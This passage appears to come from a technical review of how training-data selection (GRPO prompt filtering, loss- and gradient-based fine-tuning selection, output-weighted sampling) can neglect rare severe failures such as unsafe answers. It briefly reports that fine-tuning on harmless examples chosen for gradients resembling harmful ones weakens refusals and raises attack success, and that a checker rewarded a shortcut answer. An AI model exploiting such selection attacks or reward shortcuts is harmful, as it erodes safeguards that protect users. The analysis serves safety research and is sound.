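Choosing pairs with large gaps doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that keeps the prompts with the most varied responses and then picks the pair with the largest gap. The tests covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters and data on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The rule was no better than random selection at raising the share of responses that a judge preferred, and each round took about 20 times as long. One reason may be that all candidates came from the model in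 training, so the gaps were probably smaller than among responses from 30 different models. The rule did prevent some training runs from collapsing. In harmlessness training with one of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 points of general benchmark accuracy with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but only 0.4 points with selected pairs.

The largest reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the result of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a larger reward model that simulated human choices. They selected comparisons by uncertainty, but they also updated the policy after every 64 comparisons and changed the training signal to keep performance from collapsing, so the tenfold reduction can't be attributed to selection alone.

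None of these experiments measured rare or severe errors. Several used harmlessness data but reported averages over all pairs or prompts. Asghari and colleagues tested on 1,000 prompts, and a sample of that size has about a 10% chance of including a kind of prompt that occurs once in 10,000. Averages can hide even large changes. In some of Oh and colleagues' harmlessness runs, the judge preferred the trained model more than 90% of the time while the model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10%.

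## Dropping prompts that a model almost always gets right

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check answers automatically, so a developer can train a language model on rewards without asking people to compare responses. Computing time is then the main constraint, because the model writes several long answers to every training prompt. Many developers save time by skipping prompts that the model nearly always gets right. This usually reduces accuracy on mathematics problems only slightly, but the skipped prompts include those on which the model rarely fails.

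### Rewards within a group

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

$A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. If four answers are right and four are wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the developer has used compute to generate eight answers whose rewards produce no update.

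Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that such groups make up about half of a uniformly sampled batch. The share grows as the model improves.

### Ways to skip easy prompts

Zero-variance filtering discards groups whose answers all get the same reward, and samples more prompts until every group in the batch has differing rewards. DAPO, a widely used extension of GRPO, does this under the name "dynamic sampling". The model still has to write the discarded answers, which can double or triple the number of answers it writes per training step.

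Other methods avoid this computation by predicting a prompt's pass rate, the probability that the model answers it correctly. Many favor prompts with a predicted pass rate near 0.5. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small text model alongside the main one to predict pass rates, and keeps prompts with predictions from 0.2 to 0.8.

Some developers also remove easy prompts permanently. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) train only on prompts where at least half of the eight answers are wrong, and delete a prompt once more than 80% are right. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the language model's developers retested their prompts between major training stages and removed the easiest ones each time.

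A prompt meets Zhang and Stratos's threshold for deletion if the model answers it correctly seven times out of eight (87.5%), so it can be deleted just after the model has failed on it. If the model's true failure rate on a prompt is 10%, the prompt has an 81% chance of deletion after each set of eight answers.

### Pass rates and gradient length

If a fraction $p$ of a group's answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The average size is

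$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the average size is $2p(1-p)$, the same expression as the expected gradient length for a yes-or-no label.

The gradient also depends on how strongly the parameters affect an answer's probability, so a large advantage doesn't guarantee a long gradient. But in *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) computed the gradients while training models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and found a correlation near 1 between gradient length and the size of the advantage. Choosing prompts with pass rates near 0.5 is therefore roughly the same as choosing those with the longest gradients.

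In uncertainty sampling, $p$ was the model's own prediction, which could be confidently wrong. Here $p$ is the measured share of right answers, so an error that the model makes every time lowers $p$ even when the model is confident. But GRPO can't learn from that error either, because every answer in the group is wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the same limit in program verification, where GRPO learns mainly from tasks that the model solves inconsistently.

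### A prompt that fails one time in a thousand

Suppose the model fails on a prompt with probability $q$, independently each time. A group of eight is usable if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer, which has a probability of

$$1 - (1-q)^8 - q^8$$

If the model keeps answering until it has produced at least one of each, it needs $1/q + 1/(1-q) - 1$ answers on average.

| Failure rate | Usable groups of eight | Answers needed for one right and one wrong |
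|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3 |
| 10% | 57% | 10 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000 |

A typical training run samples far fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt. Okonkwo and colleagues made 300 updates with 256 prompts each, from a set of about 17,000. Uniform sampling would select each prompt about 4.5 times, so a prompt with a 0.1% failure rate would have about a 3.5% chance of producing even one usable group.

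The model is more likely to learn to avoid a failure if many prompts trigger it. With 1,000 such prompts, the run would contain about 36 usable groups, and what the model learned from them might carry over to the other prompts. A failure that only a handful of prompts trigger would probably never appear in the run.

Zero-variance filtering doesn't worsen the neglect of rare failures. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that dropping equal-reward groups changes the size of the average update but not its direction, because those groups contributed nothing to it. If a rare failure appears, its group has mixed rewards and the filter keeps it. Selection by predicted pass rate is more harmful, because the model never answers the prompts that the rule skips. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule discards some prompts that would have produced mixed groups. At a failure rate of 10%, more than half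 of the groups would have been mixed.

Eight right answers are also weak evidence that a model has mastered a prompt. A model that fails a prompt 31% of the time will answer it correctly eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 right answers in a row.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied this problem for hard prompts, using a small model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They labeled a prompt "hard" if its pass rate was at most 10%. Two evaluations that each used eight answers per prompt would agree on only about 63% of the prompts that either one labeled hard. Reaching 90% agreement would take a projected 242 answers per prompt. Labels for mastered prompts are probably unreliable near their thresholds for the same reason.

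### How normalization amplifies a rare failure

When one answer in a group of eight is wrong, its advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, about −2.65, while the seven right answers get +0.38 each. A wrong answer in an evenly split group gets only −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore increases the penalty for a rare failure once the model has produced it.

In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this effect deliberately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on two prompts, one that it got right about one time in eight and an "easy-but-brittle" one that it got wrong about one time in eight. Given eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved 22.2% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. Replacing the brittle prompt with one whose results had varied more during training lowered this to 19.8%. Training on 1,209 prompts gave 25.2%.

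So occasional failures on easy prompts can be valuable training data, at least for mathematics. But Pang and colleagues also discard candidate prompts with a pass rate above 7/8, which would exclude a prompt that the model fails once in a thousand attempts.

The amplification is limited because no advantage in a group of eight can go below −2.65, even if the true failure rate is one in a million. Building on earlier work, Okonkwo and colleagues show that with very large groups, GRPO's updates on average maximize the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate, instead of the sum of pass rates. This function is steep near 0 and 1, so raising a pass rate from 90% to 99% counts about 2.4 times as much as raising one from 50% to 59%. With groups of eight, their formula gives a small improvement at a pass rate of 99.9% about 1.4 times the weight of an equal improvement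 at 50%.

Plain GRPO thus slightly favors prompts that the model has nearly mastered, though the benefit comes in a few large updates that a short run may miss. A factor of 1.4 is also far too small to compensate when a failure does 1,000 times as much harm.

Giving a severe failure a much lower reward may not help, because the normalization cancels it. Suppose a lethal answer gets a reward of −1,000 and seven good answers get 1 each. The lethal answer's advantage is −2.65, the same as if its reward were 0. If one of the seven good answers is replaced by an ordinary mistake with a reward of 0, the mistake's advantage is about +0.38, almost the same as that of a right answer, so training would reinforce it. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the lone lethal answer would have an advantage of about −876, which preserves the severity but would probably make training unstable.

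Normalization also amplifies the checker's errors. In an example from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning, and the checker rewarded it because the number was correct. If such an answer is the only one in its group to earn a reward, GRPO strongly reinforces the shortcut that produced it.

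When a model almost always gets a prompt right, most of its apparent failures can be right answers that the checker wrongly rejected. If the model fails 0.1% of the time and the checker rejects 1% of right answers, about ten in eleven apparent failures are right answers. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* warns that small checker errors can dominate the gradient at this stage and halt learning. This is a good reason to drop such prompts, unless the failures are severe enough to justify a better checker.

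### Savings on mathematics problems

The table compares four methods with standard alternatives. The first three select prompts in the ways described above, and the fourth selects among answers the model has already written. Accuracy is an average over several mathematics benchmarks.

| Selection rule | Compared with | Computing effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8 | DAPO | 530 GPU hours instead of 905 | 39.4% instead of 39.8% |
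| Pass rate tracked over time | Dynamic sampling | 57% fewer answers | 37.6% instead of 36.5% |
| At least half wrong, with permanent deletion | DAPO | 50 training rounds instead of 80 | 63.0% instead of 61.8% |
| Answers chosen by advantage and length | GRPO | 51% fewer tokens in updates to match its best competition score | 78.8% instead of 78.5% |

The third result is the hardest to attribute to selection, because Zhang and Stratos also changed the training objective and a round of their method can require more answers than a round of DAPO. However, they found that requiring at least half of the answers to be wrong worked much better than filtering out only groups whose answers all received the same reward.

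In the fourth method, Mohri and colleagues draw answers for the update with probability proportional to $|A|/\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the combined length of the prompt and answer, then reweight them to limit the resulting bias. In a group with one failure, the failure is seven times as likely to be drawn as a right answer of the same length. The "cost" in their title means computing effort, not harm. A failure whose prompt and answer together are four times as long is half as likely to be drawn, however dangerous it is.

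Easy prompts can be sampled less often without being dropped. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) samples each prompt with a weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.05$, where $p$ is its estimated pass rate. A prompt with a pass rate of 99.9% gets about a seventh of the weight of one at 50%, and a prompt the model always gets right can still be sampled. The method also compares each answer with a running estimate of the prompt's pass rate instead of a group average, so one wrong answer is enough for an update. At a 99.9% pass rate, the model would still need about 1,000 answers on average to produce a wrong one. On five hard mathematics benchmarks, the method was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than GRPO.

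Average accuracy may show little about what a filter has removed. Chakma and colleagues compared two filters for hard prompts. One removed 5% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%, but the resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one point, a difference too small for the experiment to measure reliably.

Removing easy prompts also isn't always best for accuracy. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full set, and the hardest problems were the least useful.

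### Mastered prompts that the model forgets

A model can also get worse on prompts it has mastered, because updates from other prompts change the same parameters. If all eight answers to a prompt are right, GRPO has no reward signal from that prompt to counter the change. Permanently deleting the prompt makes the decline harder to notice, since it never appears again in training.

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) queued some mastered prompts for the model to answer again later. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), the model's new answers to the prompt included both right and wrong ones.

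This figure alone doesn't prove forgetting, because a prompt with a constant failure rate of 3% would produce mixed groups about as often and could easily have entered the queue after eight correct answers. A controlled comparison by Qin and colleagues provides better evidence. Starting from the same model, they reviewed the same prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 training steps. Delayed review left the model less reliable on those prompts, and the gap grew with the delay.

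Reviews of mastered prompts made up about 2% of the training prompts, and average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks rose from 60.25% to 64.06%. Increasing the share to 4% or 10% brought no further improvement. Occasional reviews can therefore improve even average accuracy, but eight answers per review would still miss most failures that occur once in a thousand answers.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, traced part of the forgetting to the order in which GRPO presents its successes. They collected successful answers from GRPO runs and trained new models to imitate them, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured forgetting as the drop from a prompt's best pass rate so far to its current one. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. In one coding test, the average drop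 was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. Mixing earlier successes back into GRPO training also reduced forgetting.

### From mathematics to safety

Most of these experiments used mathematics problems, where one wrong answer in a thousand does little harm. In safety training, a prompt with a 99.9% pass rate may still deserve attention, because rare failures add up when many people use a model.

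*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to harmful requests, with rewards for safe answers, and derives the same formula for usable groups. It mainly addresses the opposite extreme, where every answer in a group is unsafe. This happened in half of its groups of eight answers. Adding safe example answers, along with several other changes, reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's average error, which combines harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, from 15.5% with plain GRPO to 1.9%.

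Chen and colleagues interpret the missing signal on prompts that the model nearly always answers safely as a sign that training is saturated. They did not test whether rare unsafe answers remained, and their safety benchmarks used only one answer per prompt.

The claim that dropping mastered prompts would leave rare severe failures in place is therefore an inference, not an experimental result. The arithmetic supports it, because a rule that keeps only prompts with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 skips a prompt that the model fails one time in a thousand, however harmful the failure is.

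The pass rate to aim for also depends on the goal. Okonkwo and colleagues show that when the goal is to get all $k$ answers right, the most useful prompts have a failure rate near $1/(2k)$. For $k = 8$, the largest value their method allows with groups of eight, this is about 6%. Focusing on failures that happen once in a thousand answers would mean aiming for about 500 right answers in a row. Groups of eight are far too small for that, unless the developer can make the model produce its rare bad answers more often than usual.

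## Choosing fine-tuning examples by loss, gradient or diversity

GRPO can correct a rare failure only after the model has produced it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it trains the model to imitate good responses paired with prompts. A pair can teach the safe answer to a dangerous request even if nobody has seen the model answer it badly. But a dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and many developers train on only a fraction of them.

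The recorded response in each fine-tuning example serves as its label, so a selection rule can use the actual loss or gradient instead of an average over possible labels. As in the three-group pool, such a rule can find confident errors that scores for unlabeled data tend to miss, but it also favors other examples with unexpected responses, including mislabeled ones.

### Similar task scores, different refusal rates

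Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, tested how selection changes a model's behavior. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on parts of a pool of about 300,000 pairs, which included conversations, code, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests. Each rule could select 10% of the pool's tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The loss rule picked pairs with a high loss under the current model, the quality rule used ratings, for instance from a judge model, and the diversity rule spread its choices across the feature space. The results are averages over three random seeds:

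| Selection rule | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 |
| Attribute balancing | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 |

The loss and quality rules differ by 0.8 points in task score but by 8.2 points in the rate of refusing harmful requests. With the loss rule, the model failed to refuse 23.1% of harmful requests, compared with 18.8% for random selection.

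It is hard to tell how much of this is random variation. Zeng and colleagues report the spread between seeds only for the task score, so the one-point difference in refusals between diversity and random selection may be noise. They also combine all the behavioral changes into a drift score, which they say is measured in standard deviations between seeds. Every rule scores below 1, which would put even the largest changes within the noise. Either they computed the score differently from how they describe it, or the evidence is weaker than the refusal rates suggest.

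### How reweighting changes behavior

Selecting data amounts to giving each of the pool's $N$ examples a weight $w_i$, which is zero for rejected examples. The weights add up to 1, and training minimizes $\sum_i w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i)$. Let $a_i$ be 1 if a response has some attribute, such as being a refusal, and 0 if it doesn't. The attribute's share of the training data is then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i + \sum_i \left(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\right) a_i$$

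The last term is the change from the attribute's share of the pool. It is nonzero whenever the weights correlate with the attribute, even if nobody meant to select for it. Responses with refusal language were 1.47 times as common in the data selected by the quality rule as in the pool, and long answers were 1.68 times as common. If 10% of the pool's responses had refusal language, 14.7% of the training data would have it.

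Each training step moves the parameters along the average gradient of the selected examples. Two selections can improve the task score equally while one increases refusals and the other reduces them, because the task score doesn't constrain the parameters that affect only refusals.

Zeng and colleagues say that the attribute shares predict the direction of each change, but their results contain an exception. The loss rule also selected refusal language at 1.25 times its rate in the pool, yet the model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. The kind of request being refused probably matters too, and a count of refusals doesn't capture it.

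### Matching the pool's mixture

Their attribute-balancing rule adds a penalty to an ordinary selection score. It chooses the set $S$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i + \lambda\, c(S) - \rho\, \lVert \mu(S) - \mu(\text{pool}) \rVert^2$$

where $s_i$ is the example's score, $c(S)$ rewards coverage and $\mu$ lists the shares of attributes such as length, refusal, hedging and topic. Added to the quality rule, it kept nearly all of the gain in task score and brought both refusal rates close to those under random selection. Balancing topics alone was not enough, since answers were still about 11% longer than under random selection, compared with 3% for the full rule.

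This experiment did not measure rare severe failures, because its refusal rates are averages over benchmark prompts. Matching the pool's mixture also keeps rare examples as rare as they were in the pool. If 30 of the 300,000 pairs teach a model to refuse a particular dangerous request, a matched 10% sample would contain about three of them.

The penalty doesn't even guarantee those three, because it squares differences in shares. Leaving out an attribute with a share of 0.0001 adds only 0.00000001 to the squared distance, while a share of long answers that is one percentage point too high adds 0.0001, or 10,000 times as much. The rule can balance only attributes that somebody has listed.

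### Long gradients from harmless examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, selected by the actual gradient norm. From 15,000 harmless instruction examples, they took the fifth with the longest gradients, a random fifth, or the fifth closest to the median. They then measured how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests:

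| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly classification tasks and short factual questions, with recorded answers much shorter than the model would have written. Their gradients were large because the format was unfamiliar, and learning that format weakened the model's refusals. *Follow the Gradient* describes a more targeted selection method, in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples with gradients similar to those of harmful ones raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

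Bach and colleagues recommend discarding examples with an unusually high or low loss, then training on the remaining examples that have medium gradients. This protects the average refusal rate. But if the pool held a few safe answers to requests that the model confidently gets wrong, this rule would probably discard those answers first.

### Diversity and group size

A diversity rule can avoid both extremes of loss, but its treatment of a small group depends on its details. *Aligning the Query Space* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a log-determinant objective and replaces it with a faster greedy method. The method picks the example with the highest score, then lowers the scores of similar examples. In one version, an example's initial score is its total similarity to everything in the pool.

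In the three-group pool with separate directions, the initial scores would be 90,000 for prompts in A, 9,900 in B and 100 in C. Picking one prompt from A reduces the scores of all the others in A to zero, so the second pick comes from B and the third from C. But with 300 directions and a budget of 30, the program would take one prompt from each of the 30 largest groups and miss a small dangerous one. Under the ordinary log-determinant, that group would have a 10% chance of being sampled.

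The method selected at most 1,000 of the 52,000 examples in a popular instruction dataset. Training on those examples matched or beat training on the full dataset in seven of nine comparisons of average benchmark scores.

### Pruning by gradient norm and error norm

Research on image classification has measured small and difficult groups more directly. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two scores for pruning, which means removing examples before the main training run. The first, GraNd, is the gradient norm early in training, averaged over networks that start from different random parameters. The second, EL2N, is the average length of the error vector:

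$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert p(x) - y \rVert$$

Here $p(x)$ lists the predicted class probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, an example scores 1.41 if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.001, and 0.71 if that probability is 0.5.

Training on only the half of CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) with the highest EL2N scores did not reduce accuracy. With much heavier pruning, accuracy fell sharply. Paul and colleagues suspect that keeping only the most difficult examples left out entire subpopulations.

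Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, looked at the class with the lowest accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, training on all the data gave 70.0% average accuracy and 35.8% on the worst class. After pruning, the figures were:

| Selection rule | Worst class, 80% kept | Worst class, 50% kept | Worst class, 30% kept | Average, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.0% | 30.1% | 24.7% | 59.1% |
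| Gradient norm | 39.0% | 31.7% | 12.3% | 40.4% |
| Class quotas | 40.3% | 45.3% | 34.3% | 57.2% |

Pruning a little data by gradient norm improved performance on the worst class, but pruning a lot made it much worse. The quota rule keeps more examples from classes with higher error rates, but picks at random within each class. Training on the half of the data it kept gave better performance on the worst class than training on all the data.

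A simple model with two bell-shaped classes on a line helps explain why. If the classes are equally common but one is twice as spread out, the boundary with the best average accuracy gives error rates of 12.1% for the wider class and 4.8% for the narrower one. Keeping twice as many examples from the wider class, chosen at random, moves the boundary so that both rates are 9.1%. Removing the most typical examples from each class also leaves more examples from the wider class, but the boundary doesn't move because the examples near it haven't changed.

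All classes in CIFAR-100 are the same size, so its worst class is difficult rather than rare. Vysogorets and colleagues also made some classes in another dataset up to 20 times smaller than others. The quotas again beat EL2N on both average and worst-class accuracy.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied rare groups within classes. On the photographs of land and water birds, keeping the 40% of images with the highest EL2N scores gave 74.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 58.2% for random selection. On a dataset of toxic online comments, the same method gave 63.0%, compared with 77.4% for random selection. Across all ten datasets, selecting the highest-scoring examples did better than random selection on six, tied on one and did worse on three.

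Selecting the highest-scoring examples usually favored the rare groups, but worst-group accuracy was still low when the budget was very small. In a further test, where every rule took the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest examples gave results similar to or worse than those from choosing at random. A rule that selects more examples from a rare group can therefore still fail if it selects the wrong ones.

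Newer methods combine quotas with scores. Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, recompute each class's quota after every pass through the selected data, in proportion to

$$\sqrt{p_j E_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the class's share of the full dataset and $E_j$ is the total loss on its selected examples. If average losses stayed constant, the quotas would settle in proportion to the class's share times its average loss. A class with 0.1% of the data and ten times the typical loss would get about 1% of the budget. Within a class, examples with a higher loss are more likely to enter the next round.

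The method had better worst-group accuracy than seven alternatives on six datasets. On the imbalanced datasets, training on 10% of the data beat training on all of it by more than one percentage point. But the quotas need class labels, which a dangerous type of request may not have, and they depend on loss rather than harm.

### Mislabeled examples

*When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much wrong labels can harm this kind of selection. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested a rule that selected about a third of the examples for training, favoring those with a high loss. With clean labels, the error rate was 4.4%, almost the same as with standard training. After they replaced half the labels with random ones, the rule's error rate was 33.7%, compared with 13.3% for standard training.

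Selecting by predictive entropy worked much better than the loss rule with random labels, but slightly worse when the researchers replaced images with random noise. Predictive entropy ignores the label, so it also misses confident errors.

A common remedy is to drop the highest-scoring examples. When Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images (1% of the data), and it left out more when some labels were wrong. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that dropping the top 3% sometimes improved worst-group accuracy when very few examples were kept. This filter can also remove outliers that a model can't learn from.

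The filter could also remove most of a rare dangerous group. Suppose a model is confidently wrong about all 100 prompts in C, and 1% of the labels in the pool of 100,000 are wrong. About 1,100 examples will have similarly long gradients. If a developer trains on 100 of them, about nine will come from C, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of 100 from the pool. But if the developer first drops the 1% of the pool with the longest gradients, that will remove about 91 of C's 100 prompts.

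Paul and colleagues warn against dropping high-scoring examples without a validation set, because some may be the only examples from a subpopulation. A validation set may not help with a very rare failure, because it would contain few or no examples of that failure. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* recommends comparing losses only within a class, because typical losses differ between classes. This protects a difficult class, but not a rare group within an easy one. In the example, people could instead recheck the labels of all 1,100 examples, which would separate C from the labeling mistakes with about 1% of the work of rechecking the whole pool.

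## Weighting uncertainty by the output in extreme-event prediction

Selecting examples by actual loss or gradient can reveal a confident error because the right answer is already known. Engineers who study rogue waves or ship failures usually don't have the answers in advance. They get each label from a simulation or an experiment that can take days, so they can often obtain only a few dozen or a few hundred. But the label is a number that measures how extreme the event is, such as the height of a wave or the stress on a hull. This field has produced the clearest formal statement of how information-based selection can neglect severe outcomes, and a remedy supported by experiments.

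The engineer knows how often each input occurs, for instance each pattern of waves, and wants the distribution of the output, including its tail. A surrogate, a fast statistical model fitted to the simulations so far, predicts the output for every other input, with an uncertainty for each prediction. A selection score then determines the next input to simulate.

### Scores that ignore the output

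Sapsis analyzes a linear surrogate, $y = a \cdot x + e$, where the noise $e$ has a known variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the inputs so far are $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the variance of a prediction at $x$ is

$$\sigma_e^2\,(1 + c(x)), \qquad c(x) = x^\top S^{-1} x, \qquad S = \alpha I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior. The observed outputs affect the predicted value, but they don't appear in $c$. A new simulation at $h$ replaces $S$ with $S + hh^\top$, whatever its result. An engineer could therefore calculate how uncertain the surrogate will be after 100 simulations before running the first one.

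A common rule minimizes the mean model error, the average of $c(x)$ over the inputs that occur in nature. It keeps sampling directions that have no effect on the output. In one of Sapsis's tests, for example, the output is $0.01x_1 + 2x_2$ plus noise, and the variances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 0.2. Apart from the noise, $x_2$ accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in the output. But with $n_1$ and $n_2$ samples along the two directions, the rule minimizes roughly $2/n_1 + 0.2/n_2$, which puts about 76% of the samples on $x_1$.

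Sapsis then considers the mutual information between input and output,

$$H[y] - \mathbb{E}_x H[y \mid x]$$

The second term depends only on $c$. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the first term depends on their total variance, $\sigma_e^2(1 + \bar c(h)) + V$, where $\bar c(h)$ is the mean model error after a simulation at $h$ and $V$ is the variance of the surrogate's predictions across inputs. Past outputs affect $V$, but $V$ is the same for every candidate $h$ because the calculation assumes that the new simulation will return exactly what the surrogate predicts. The choice therefore depends mainly on $\bar c(h)$, which does not depend on output values. In Sapsis's two-input tests, computing the mutual information without the Gaussian approximation led to much the same choices.

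For this model, the expected information gain about the parameters equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + c(h))$, so it does not depend on past outputs.

If the noise variance is unknown, the outputs help to estimate it, and they enter the mutual information through the term

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, \hat y(h)^2$$

where $\hat y(h)$ is the predicted output. The size of the output now matters, but the influence can be very weak. Sapsis fits $\alpha$ to the data, and it approaches zero as samples accumulate. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the factor is about 1%. In the two-input tests, treating the noise as unknown helped slightly when there were very few samples and made no difference later.

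The result doesn't carry over to every model. Scores for yes-or-no labels depend on past labels through the predicted probability $p$. In a Gaussian process, the variance formula also leaves out the outputs, but engineers usually fit the model's settings to the outputs, so the outputs affect the variance indirectly.

### Deriving the weight

Sapsis's remedy starts from the engineer's aim, an output distribution that is accurate in the tail. Let $p_0(y)$ be the density of the outputs that the surrogate predicts, and $p_+(y)$ the density after a small increase in every prediction, in proportion to its variance. If the surrogate were certain, the two densities would be almost the same. The distance between them is

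$$\int \left| \log p_+(y) - \log p_0(y) \right| dy$$

Mustafa Mohamad and Sapsis proposed this kind of measure in 2018. It compares the logarithms of the densities, so a tenfold error in the density counts equally for an everyday wave and a once-in-a-century wave. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure in information theory, multiplies the difference in logarithms by the density itself, so errors in the tail hardly count.

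When the change is small, the difference in logarithms is the change in density divided by the density, which puts $p_0$ in the denominator. Sapsis replaces the change in density with an upper bound and rewrites the integral over outputs as one over inputs. The next simulation should then minimize

$$Q(h) = \int \sigma^2(x; h)\, \frac{p_x(x)}{p_0(\hat y(x))}\, dx$$

where $p_x$ is the density of the inputs and $\sigma^2(x; h)$ is the variance at $x$ after a simulation at $h$.

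Blanchard and Sapsis (2020), in *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification*, add a simpler version without the integral. It picks the input with the largest value of

$$\sigma^2(x)\, w(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_x(x)}{p_0(\hat y(x))}$$

They call $w$ the likelihood ratio, after a similar quantity in importance sampling. The invented numbers below show what each factor does:

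| Sea state | Variance | Input density | Density of predicted output | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, ordinary wave | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, ordinary wave | 1 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Rare, huge wave | 1 | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 5 | 5 |
| Extremely rare, huge wave | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rare, huge wave, already simulated | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 5 | 0.05 |

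Plain uncertainty sampling would rank the first four equally. The weight favors the rare sea state with a huge predicted wave, but not one so improbable that it would contribute little even to the tail. Once the engineer has simulated that sea state, the variance of its prediction falls and the rule selects another.

The weight is also small for extreme values of inputs that don't affect the output. Suppose the output is a linear function of several independent Gaussian inputs with equal variances. At three standard deviations from the center along the direction that changes the output, the input and output densities have fallen by the same factor, so the weight is the same as at the center. At the same distance along a direction that doesn't change the output, only the input density has fallen, so the weight is about 1% of its central value.

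Output ranges of equal width get the same total weight across the input space. For example, all the sea states with predicted waves of 20 to 21 meters together get as much weight as all those with predicted waves of 1 to 2 meters, even if the smaller waves are a million times as common. This corrects strongly for rarity but does not further adjust for how much more damage the larger waves do.

### Tests on simulated systems

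In Sapsis's two-input tests, averaged over 400 runs, choosing samples to minimize $Q$ gave better estimates of the output's variance than the other rules, especially when one input hardly mattered. Selecting samples by mean model error or mutual information did no better than random sampling. In a test with 20 inputs and very noisy readings, minimizing $Q$ gave estimates about ten times as accurate from the first few samples. It had no advantage in a nonlinear test where both inputs were about equally variable and equally important.

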